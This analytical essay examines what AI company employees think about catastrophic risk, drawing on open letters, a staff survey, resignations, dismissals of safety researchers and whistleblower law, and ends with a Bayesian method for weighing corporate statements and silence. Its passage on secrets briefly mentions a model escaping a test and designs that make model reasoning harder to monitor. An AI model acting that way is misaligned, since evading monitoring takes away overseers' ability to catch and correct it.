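| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers | Leadership's public stance |
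|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Company endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Company endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 17% | No company comment by 29 July |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Chief executive argued against its outlook |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Varied |

The share of each company's staff that signed is harder to work out. Huxiu estimated about one in four at Anthropic, which would mean a staff of roughly 2,100. But *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put the headcount above 5,000 in late November, so either the company more than doubled in four months or the share was lower. Anthropic's 533 signers would be 11% of 5,000 people. Since the company was growing, the true share in July was probably between 11% and 25%. Google's 191 signers are fewer than two in a thousand of its workforce, but that figure is almost meaningless because most of the workforce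 has nothing to do with frontier models.

### Why it was not a revolt

Much of the management at Anthropic and OpenAI joined in the warning from a thousand employees. Anthropic's signers included Dario Amodei and at least four of his cofounders. One of those cofounders was Jared Kaplan, the responsible scaling officer, who together with Amodei decided on Anthropic's releases under its 2025 policy. OpenAI's signers included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

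Both companies then endorsed it. OpenAI said that the world might at some point have to control the speed of AI-driven development, and that it wanted to work with other labs and open-source developers to help build the means to do so.

Employees who signed at either company were agreeing with its official position rather than dissenting from it. An Anthropic engineer who thought the statement exaggerated the danger would have been the dissenter. Signers also reached opposite conclusions about what to do. Jacob Coxon resigned six weeks after signing, while Evan Hubinger stayed.

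Meta was different. Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist, signed and commented that AI would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". On the same day, Huxiu reported, Mark Zuckerberg published "The AI Future Is for Everyone" in the Wall Street Journal. He found it baffling that so many people who build AI constantly talk of doom, and argued that the real danger was the idea that AI is safe only if very few people control it.

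Zuckerberg objected to the alarm itself, while his chief scientist publicly shared it. Their views were still partly compatible, since someone could think that AI is very dangerous and also that concentrating control over it would be worse. Meta employees who signed were departing from their chief executive's outlook, whereas Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with theirs. A single signature from Meta is therefore better evidence of personal worry, even though Anthropic supplied more than eight times as many.

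### What a signature reveals

Signing the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down, and an employee who put the risk of losing control at 2% could sign it as honestly as one who put it at 50%. Signers' comments, all made in a personal capacity, show some of this range. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, with immense benefits and risks.

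Some signers may have had other motives. Huxiu relayed a suspicion from the forum Hacker News that the leading American companies wanted to change the rules because they were losing. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had just topped the rankings. That motive could help explain why the companies endorsed the statement, and employees who own shares have some of the same interest. It is a less convincing explanation for people like Gao, who described the danger in stronger terms than their employers did.

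John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", a reason unrelated to persuading the government. In List's terms, he wanted to turn a view that many employees held separately into a common attitude, one that each knew the others held. The list of names did that across competing companies, at least for the people who signed openly.

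Many more people didn't sign than did. Some may have thought the statement alarmist, others too weak, and many were probably busy or heard about it late. On this evidence alone, the share of Anthropic's staff who saw a real risk of losing control could have been anywhere from about a tenth to nearly all.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic began polling its staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with those of the American public. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

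A Korean account of the survey, Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, describes how it worked. Between 9 and 12 August, 1,334 employees from all departments answered. That would be 27% of a staff of 5,000, and more if the staff was smaller in August. The questions covered five subjects:

- what AI will be able to do
- how widely people will adopt it
- how much it will do without supervision
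- how much time it will save
- how easily people who lose their jobs will find new ones

None of the five is the risk of catastrophe. The researchers also noted several times in their paper that the answers were not Anthropic's plans or official forecast.

The 91% reflects an expectation of fast progress, which is only one part of a risk estimate. Many warnings about AI rest on the same expectation, so the figure is sometimes easy to mistake for a measure of alarm. Suppose two employees both think there is a 95% chance that AI will be capable of Nobel-level discoveries by 2030. If AI reaches that level, one sees a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other sees a 30% chance. Their overall estimates of the risk of catastrophe from such AI are then about 1% and 29%. Both employees would be among the 91%, so the survey would not show this difference.

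The results are also less exact than they look. Anthropic did not weight the answers to match the make-up of its staff, so departments with higher response rates counted for more. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Employees could only skip a question, so some who were unsure may have guessed. The researchers could use answers from only 1,093 of the 1,334 employees to calculate the economic growth that each person's answers implied.

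The answers of the median Anthropic employee surveyed implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, against 5.4% for the median member of the public. The US economy has not grown by as much as 17.1% in any year since the Second World War. Most of the Anthropic respondents therefore seem to expect AI to transform the world within four years, whether or not they think the change will be safe.

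The survey also helps explain why insiders and outsiders might disagree about risk. Both groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, and in each group people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The researchers concluded that staff and the public reason about the labour market in much the same way but have had different experiences of AI. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, part of the gap between Anthropic's staff and everyone else comes from different forecasts of progress. But nobody has tested this, and people who expected fast progress may have been more likely to join Anthropic.

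### A survey about raising concerns

The AI Whistleblower Initiative is a nonprofit that works to protect AI company employees who raise concerns. It has run an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questions take about five minutes and an extended set takes another ten. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works.

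AIWI needed to know that its respondents worked at AI companies without learning who they were, a problem that *Pacing the Frontier* avoided by checking badges. AIWI recruited through channels that gave it some idea of where people worked, included trivia that only insiders would know, and looked for inconsistent answers. These checks would probably exclude a casual impostor, but a recent former employee could pass most of them. AIWI also promised not to collect metadata but told respondents that it monitored metadata on how they completed the survey, which could put off the cautious people it wanted to reach.

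AIWI promised a report on its survey but had published no results by June 2026. The survey covers whether employees know of concerns, what stops them from speaking up, which channels they use and how companies evaluate what they hear, so even good results would not show how dangerous employees think AI is. An employee could report that her company handles concerns badly and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

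Older surveys of experts don't measure what employees of AI companies now think about the risk. The headline figures from the 2022 AI Impacts poll, for example, mix company staff with academics and predate the release of ChatGPT.

### Insiders who doubt that new models can be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about keeping the best models for internal use only.

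Multiple employees at frontier companies said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and other staff told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining on a recent model to allow more security work. Neither company denied that its employees had these doubts, at least in the replies that Mills quoted. Anthropic's reply supports the more worried side of the debate, since the company rejects the idea that a dangerous model becomes acceptable when only its developer can use it.

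Two dozen sources, though many for a news story, are very few for estimating employee opinion. Suppose the two companies together employ 8,000 people and only 2% of them think the new models are too dangerous to release. Those 160 people would be more than enough to supply every source. Some of the sources may not have been employees, since Mills spoke to people inside and outside the companies. When the sources said that "many" colleagues agreed, they were describing the people they knew, and worried people tend to know one another.

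Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He may be reporting their views accurately, but the researchers he knows are not a representative sample of any wider group.

The complaint about executives seems to conflict with Samuel Marks's remark in September that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, but both could be right. An executive might consider a catastrophe more likely than his staff do and still approve a release that they would stop, because he tolerates more risk or expects rivals to go ahead anyway. To his staff, he could easily seem out of touch. Marks may also have meant senior researchers rather than executives, and he was describing Anthropic, while Mills's sources came from more than one company. Nobody has put the same question to executives and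 staff, so there are no figures to compare.

### The resignations of February 2026

Employees can also express a view by leaving. On 16 February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the past week, warning of risks.

The best-known departures that week had different causes. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it had begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained in the New York Times that she feared the company would exploit what users confided. Her objection was about how a company might treat its users, and it would make sense even to someone who thought the chance of extinction was zero. Headlines that grouped the two departures together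 made them look like a single protest about the same danger.

A resignation is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature, because the person gives up a salary and often shares. But it is weak evidence of what other employees believe. A company with 3,000 employees and annual turnover of 10% loses about six people a week, so a couple of departures close together need no special explanation. The reasons those people gave in writing are more informative than their departures.

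Colleagues' reactions can be even more informative. Nolan considered Coxon's resignation in September unusual because important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning. Their endorsements showed that his fears were not limited to people who were leaving. After the February departures, outsiders had much less evidence to judge by.

### Employees who worry less than their employer

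Most of this evidence comes from people who are worried, partly because of how it was collected. The July statement offered no way to sign against it. Reporters have little reason to quote an engineer who thinks the next model will be fine, and people rarely resign in public because their company is too cautious. Yet at a company whose chief executive talks of a 10 to 25% chance that civilisation collapses, employees could be much less worried than the chief executive.

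Marks's remark implies that many people at Anthropic are relatively calm about the risk, because if concern rises with seniority, junior staff are on average calmer than their leaders. The company's growth also suggests this. According to Nolan, most early employees came from the AI safety community, and three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre.

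Growth can change a company's average opinion even if no one changes their mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of Anthropic's first 1,000 employees were very worried about catastrophe, and that 30% of the next 4,000 were. The share of very worried staff would have fallen from 80% to 40%, while the founders kept saying the same things in public. Something like this could happen at any company that starts with people who are worried about the risk and then hires thousands of engineers, salespeople and accountants.

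The figures from Anthropic's survey concern AI progress rather than danger. Roughly one respondent in eleven did not expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and a little under half did not expect it to be able to do 80% of their own work by then. According to the July statement, which Anthropic endorsed, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Employees who doubt that AI will be able to do most of their work by 2030 might well doubt this too, and might therefore think the dangers are further away.

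Some senior scientists have said publicly that fears of extinction are overblown. In May 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the one-sentence statement about reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Two months later Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, and three academics published the essay *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* in Noema magazine. They argued that AI acting by itself was very unlikely to wipe out humanity, partly because it depends on people to maintain the physical systems it runs on. They also argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes.

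Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was even more dismissive, telling the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI becoming a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." This view would have made him a conspicuous dissenter at Anthropic, but it was close to Zuckerberg's, and Zhao's was the view that stood out at Meta two years later. Because the same opinion can be dissent at one company and the usual view at another, counting dissenters does not show which company's scientists are more worried.

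### How far apart the views are

Opinion inside these companies clearly ranges widely, from employees who want to stop training new models to scientists who think the danger of extinction is an illusion. How employees are distributed between these views is unknown. At Anthropic, the most open of the companies on this subject, Hubinger and Amodei have given figures of 10% or more, but they were answering different questions, and two prominent people who chose to speak can't represent 5,000. There is even less evidence about Google and Meta, since the people who signed in July are a tiny fraction of their staff.

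The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* chose whether to sign and did not give a probability, so their signatures cannot be used to estimate the share of Anthropic employees who put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. More signatures would not help much, but a random sample of only 100 employees would give an estimate with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, if everyone answered honestly.

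A survey would also need a second question to learn how much risk each employee would accept. In July, executives and staff signed the same sentence about "a real risk". By November, some staff were accusing executives of not taking the risk seriously enough. Those staff may have raised their estimates of the risk, or they may have discovered that executives were willing to accept more risk than the staff were. Anthropic polled its staff between the two events, but asked about discoveries, jobs and growth.

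## Why dissent stays hidden and when it comes out

Without a representative survey of AI company employees, outsiders mostly learn about internal dissent when an employee chooses to reveal it. That choice depends on what she would lose by speaking up as well as on how worried she is.

### Five choices for a worried employee

Suppose a safety researcher at Tarn puts the chance that its next model causes a catastrophe at 1 in 50, while the executives put it below 1 in 1,000. Her easiest option is to stay silent. She loses only some peace of mind, and outsiders can't tell her from a colleague who agrees with the executives.

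An employee who objects internally might change the decision, but she also risks annoying the people who control her projects and promotions. Outsiders usually don't see the objection at the time. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, revealed only after he resigned in May 2024 that he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024).

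Some people who objected internally have lost their jobs, though the reasons are in dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher, said he received a formal warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the board, according to *OpenAI #8*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. OpenAI later fired him for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive (Tech Brew, 2026), within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is trying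 to prove it in a lawsuit. He claims the company fired him for repeatedly warning its leaders about the risks of its Grok models, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026).

An employee who speaks publicly also risks her job, and she usually can't publish the evidence behind her opinion, so outsiders see a conclusion with little support. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details. But one of the signers' main complaints was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details, so their absence was weak evidence against the signers.

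She could instead report to an authority, which can examine documents that she can't publish. Doing so takes time and probably requires a lawyer, and the public may never hear about it. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the commission acted. Fortune reported that another group of former employees took their worries about OpenAI's restructuring to state officials. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later secured the agreement that lets OpenAI's safety committee halt a release, but it is hard to tell how much the former employees contributed.

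Finally, she can leave, but she then gives up her salary, any unvested shares, access to new evidence and a say in what Tarn does. Outsiders see that she has gone, but they learn why only if she explains or a colleague leaks her farewell note. TechBriefly (2026) quoted one in which a researcher described a tension at OpenAI between rigorous analysis and "serving as an informal promotional entity".

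### What keeps people quiet

Employees promise to keep company information confidential, and a broad promise can cover test results, internal arguments and even the fact that colleagues disagree. Companies can also restrict what their researchers publish. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

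Non-disparagement terms go further, because they prohibit criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Signers could not even mention the agreement, so outsiders could not know that former employees had a reason to keep quiet. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI backed down and he kept his shares.

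OpenAI then dropped these terms from future contracts. It also released former employees from them, except where the company had made the same promise in return. AIWI adds that Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns. OpenAI has also published a raising-concerns policy that prohibits retaliation. These changes removed the most obvious contractual barrier, but employees at both companies still have to keep information confidential.

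Owning shares in a company can discourage people from criticizing it, even without a special clause. Todor Markov was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to file a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. He spoke up anyway, but others in his position may stay silent, so outsiders won't know they disagree.

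A safety researcher may also fear losing influence. She can affect a release only if executives trust her enough to show her the results and ask for her advice. If she thinks her advice makes a catastrophe even slightly less likely, she may decide that keeping quiet in public is safer for everyone. This reasoning is sometimes correct, but a researcher who wants to keep a well-paid job also has a personal motive to accept it.

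Loyalty matters too. Many employees like their colleagues and believe in the company's mission, so public criticism can feel like a betrayal.

Some employees also avoid criticising their company because they don't want to help a less careful competitor. An employee who shares the low opinion of rivals that Jacob Coxon described at Anthropic will not want to drive away customers or recruits. She can still warn about AI in general, since that does not favour any one company. This may help to explain posts like Evan Hubinger's, which combined an alarming estimate of the danger with a defence of his employer.

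### Secrets and opinions

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. If an employee explained exactly how a model escaped from a test, someone might use the same method, and a leaked training technique could help a reckless competitor. The signers of the 2024 letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, wanted the freedom to criticise, but they accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

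One way to tell secrecy from suppression is to ask whether the employee could have expressed her view without revealing the secret. Someone who writes that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone reveals nothing about any model, so a company that punished her for it would be suppressing an opinion. Another way is to check whether the company treats good news the same way. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that companies largely let researchers share triumphs and attack rivals on X. If employees may boast about an unreleased model in public but not worry about it there, the company is doing more than protecting secrets.

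The hardest cases are those where the secret is the reason for the worry. Developers currently catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a new design made this reasoning less informative, the details would be commercially valuable, but they would also be a reason to think the model more dangerous. An employee could not fully explain her concern without revealing part of the design. An outside auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion. That works only if employees know what they may tell the auditor, which was disputed at OpenAI in autumn 2026.

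### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people for mishandling "sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal identified them as researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the Journal's report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

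They had also been outspoken. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that Balesni posted on 10 September that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak, whom OpenAI would fire within three weeks, wrote the next day that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

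The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, which they published on 8 October. Each described a different situation:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face breach. He wrote separately that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. The letter says that policies for the investigation were still developing and that he made every effort to follow them.
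- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. He says he consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and understood that senior people supported the work.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

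They also denied leaking to The Information about a supposed new design that would make models harder to monitor. They argued that the publication's article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no specifics and did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

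Both accounts could be partly right. Korbak could have shared something in good faith while the rules were unsettled, and OpenAI could sincerely have judged that he went too far. OpenAI might be withholding details to protect people's privacy, to prepare for a lawsuit, or because the details would look weak in public. The timing is suspicious but not conclusive. People who investigate incidents with outside auditors handle a lot of sensitive material, so they have more chances to break a rule about it, and they are also likely to be among the most worried. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, but no public evidence proves or refutes this.

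The effect on their former colleagues depends less on the true reason than on what those colleagues believe. An employee who had seen Korbak post criticism and then lose his job would not know whether to stop posting, stop talking to METR or just check her email permissions. She might do all three. A more specific explanation from OpenAI would have told her what to avoid, and the letter asks for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. Until employees have such rules, a fall in public criticism from OpenAI is poor evidence that they have become less worried. (The next section puts numbers on this kind of silence.)

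### What brings dissent out

Despite these barriers, employees of AI companies criticise their employers remarkably often. One reason is that the best researchers are scarce. According to *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'* (Ngo, 2025), after Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers in 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Chen promised to adjust pay, and Curi reports that the competition pushed a few researchers' pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers.

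This bargaining power is very unequal. A famous scientist who could join a competitor next week risks much less than a recruiter or a junior engineer whose visa depends on her job. So outsiders hear disproportionately from people who are hard to replace, whether or not their views are typical.

Researchers seem to have influenced company policy as well as public debate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

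OpenAI replied that it welcomes internal debate but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". This is more compatible with the employees' account than it seems, because researchers study the technology and tell executives what they find. But Curi's sources also gave an explanation in which researchers matter less: executives had adapted to political backlash and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. The employees may be exaggerating their influence. Brockman's cancelled donation is better evidence of that influence than the bills are, since a technical finding is an unlikely reason to stop funding a political group. None of these examples shows that researchers can stop a release.

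Dissent also comes out more easily when companies tolerate public posting. Every signer of the 2024 letter who still worked at OpenAI was anonymous. In July 2026 most signers of *Pacing the Frontier* gave their names, and Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 letter criticised the companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 statement. But Korbak's and Balesni's posts in September went well beyond anything OpenAI had endorsed.

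People are also more willing to speak after a colleague has done so. Coxon's resignation led Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers to post their views, and within two days Balesni made a similar statement at a competing company.

A small difference in one employee's caution can determine how many speak out. Suppose ten employees at Tarn are equally worried about the danger. One will speak alone, another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. The first person speaks, and eventually all ten do. Now suppose the second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues instead of one. The first person speaks and nobody follows. A journalist would find ten critics in the first case and one in the second, although the employees are equally worried in both.

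### What the law protects

No current whistleblower law protects an employee simply because she thinks her company underestimates a risk or accepts too much of it. The main laws and proposals differ on whether she can report a danger when nobody has broken a law.

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | Can she report a danger if no law has been broken? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if it is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
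| EU AI Act, whose whistleblower protection began in August 2026 | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Generally no |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not posts on X. The reports must concern a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. Coxon, whose job was training models, probably would not have qualified, but someone in Hubinger's job might.

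SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of SB 53 itself, and a disagreement about risk can sometimes lead to such a report. The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI answered that it didn't need the safeguards because the model could not act independently for long periods, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this (Fortune, 2026). An OpenAI tester who thought the model could do so would have had both a technical disagreement and a reason to suspect a violation. Similarly, if Tarn publicly called the risk very low while all 60 of its safety researchers disagreed, one of them might report the statement as misleading. But she could not report a violation on this basis if Tarn had said nothing,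 or if she agreed with the estimate and only thought the risk was too high to accept.

The EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive can protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. An employee could use it to report that a company had skipped a required risk assessment, but not merely that she would have estimated a higher risk. Most staff of the leading American companies work outside the EU and might not be able to rely on the directive.

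U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that an employee would need only a good-faith belief, not proof that anyone had broken a law, to be protected. So the Tarn researcher might be protected if she reported a particular way the next model could cause a disaster. A general view that AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation within ten years would probably not be specific enough.

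Another proposal could weaken the protection employees already have under SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Its effect on employees would depend on the final wording and on what Congress put in SB 53's place.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an older law passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. It would help a researcher who thought the prospectus hid a known danger, but not one who thought the company had disclosed the danger honestly and should stop anyway.

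### When worried people leave

Like rapid hiring, departures can change a company's average opinion without any new evidence or anyone changing their mind. Suppose Tarn has 100 researchers, of whom 30 put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 70 put it at 2%. The average is 7.4%. If half of the more worried group resigns, the average falls to 5.2%. Staff surveys before and after would make it look as though Tarn's researchers had become less worried, perhaps because of a reassuring result.

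The average can even fall at two companies at once without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the fifteen who left Tarn join a competitor with 85 researchers, whose average estimate is 30%. The fifteen's estimate of 20% is above Tarn's average, so Tarn's average falls when they leave. It is below the competitor's average, which falls to 28.5% when they join.

Departures may have lowered the average level of concern about risk at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Leike and John Schulman, a cofounder, went to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever started his own company. But nobody measured average opinion before and after, and people also leave for better pay or more interesting work. At a cautious company, people who find the caution tiresome may be the ones who leave, which would raise the average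 level of concern.

Departures also affect decisions. If each of three reviewers can veto a release and the most worried one resigns, the remaining two may unanimously approve a model she would have stopped. If Tarn replaces her with someone it already knows to be relaxed about the risk, the panel will have three members again but will be less cautious than before.

People who leave a company are often heard more widely just as they lose influence inside it. Leike's long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders became public only when he quit, after which he could no longer object in their meetings. A burst of public criticism from former employees can therefore coincide with a fall in dissent inside the company.

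## How an outsider can weigh statements, dissent and silence

An outsider who wants to know how worried a company's safety researchers are can look at its official statements, the remarks of the few employees who speak in public and the silence of everyone else. She can't take any of these at face value, but she can work out roughly how far each should change her mind. The method has four steps:

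1. For an official statement, ask how likely the company would have been to make it if its researchers had been worried.
2. For silence, ask how likely a worried researcher would have been to speak.
3. If several insiders have given estimates, combine them without counting the same evidence twice.
4. Decide whose estimates deserve more weight, and correct for motives where possible.

All four steps concern credences, not risk tolerance.

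### What a reassurance is worth

Suppose Tarn announces that its new model is safe. Before the announcement, an outsider thought it equally likely that most of Tarn's safety researchers were worried and that most were calm. How much the announcement should change her view depends on how likely Tarn was to make it in each case. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the announcement if most were worried, divided by its probability if most were calm. Her earlier odds that most were worried are the probability she gave that claim divided by the probability she gave to its being false. She multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio to get her new odds.

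If Tarn's press office drafts the announcement before the tests are finished, Tarn might make it 95% of the time when the researchers are calm and 90% of the time when they are worried. The ratio is 90/95, or about 0.95, so the announcement lowers the probability that most researchers are worried only from 50% to 49%. If Tarn would make the announcement just 20% of the time when the researchers are worried, the ratio is 20/95, or about 0.21, and the probability falls to 17%, even though the wording could be identical in both cases.

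She can learn more from a missing reassurance than from one that Tarn gives. If Tarn says nothing about safety this time, the probability that most researchers are worried rises to 67% in the first case and 94% in the second. She should therefore compare each statement with what the company said about its previous models.

An outsider has to estimate these probabilities, and the content of a statement helps. Anthropic's September 2026 claim about its safeguards compared the company only with its competitors, so it could have been true whether its researchers were calm or terrified, and the ratio is close to 1. A registration statement that put the risk "below 1 in 1,000" would be more informative because, after *Omnicare*, a company whose own experts disagreed with that number would risk a lawsuit by printing it.

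An outsider can also consider a company's record. OpenAI's approval of a new model deserves a little more trust because the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which showed that it doesn't call every model ready.

The same test applies to alarming statements. If sceptics are right that talk of extinction is marketing, an executive who privately thought the risk was tiny might still put it at 25% in an interview, and the number would be weak evidence of what he believed.

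A company can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) retells an example from economics in which a judge knows that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, but not which ones. The judge wants to get as many cases right as possible, while the prosecutor, who knows who is guilty, wants as many convictions as possible. If the prosecutor reveals everything, the judge convicts only the 30 guilty defendants. Instead, she groups them with 29 innocent ones and truthfully tells the judge that 30 of these 59 are guilty. As far as the judge can tell, each of the 59 is more likely guilty than innocent, so he convicts them all. An AI company can similarly mislead people by choosing which test results to publish. Readers can ask whether it would have published the same tests if the results had been bad.

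### What silence is worth

The disclosure rate is the chance that a person who disagrees says so in public. To see how much this rate matters, suppose a company has 20 safety researchers. An outsider knows that either 2 or 14 of them are worried and thinks both numbers are equally likely. Only worried researchers speak out, and each decides independently whether to do so.

At a disclosure rate of 5%, each worried researcher has a 95% chance of staying silent. The chance that nobody speaks is 0.95², or 0.90, if 2 are worried and 0.95¹⁴, or 0.49, if 14 are. If these two cases were equally likely beforehand and nobody speaks, the probability that 14 are worried is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.90), or 35%.

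Suppose exactly one researcher speaks. If 2 are worried, either could speak while the other stays silent, so the probability is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095. If 14 are worried, it is 14 × 0.05 × 0.95¹³, or 0.36. The probability that 14 are worried therefore rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.095), or 79%.

The same calculation gives very different results if each worried person has a 30% chance of speaking. The probability that nobody speaks is then 0.49 if 2 people are worried and 0.0068 if 14 are. The probability that exactly one person speaks is 0.42 if 2 are worried and 0.041 if 14 are.

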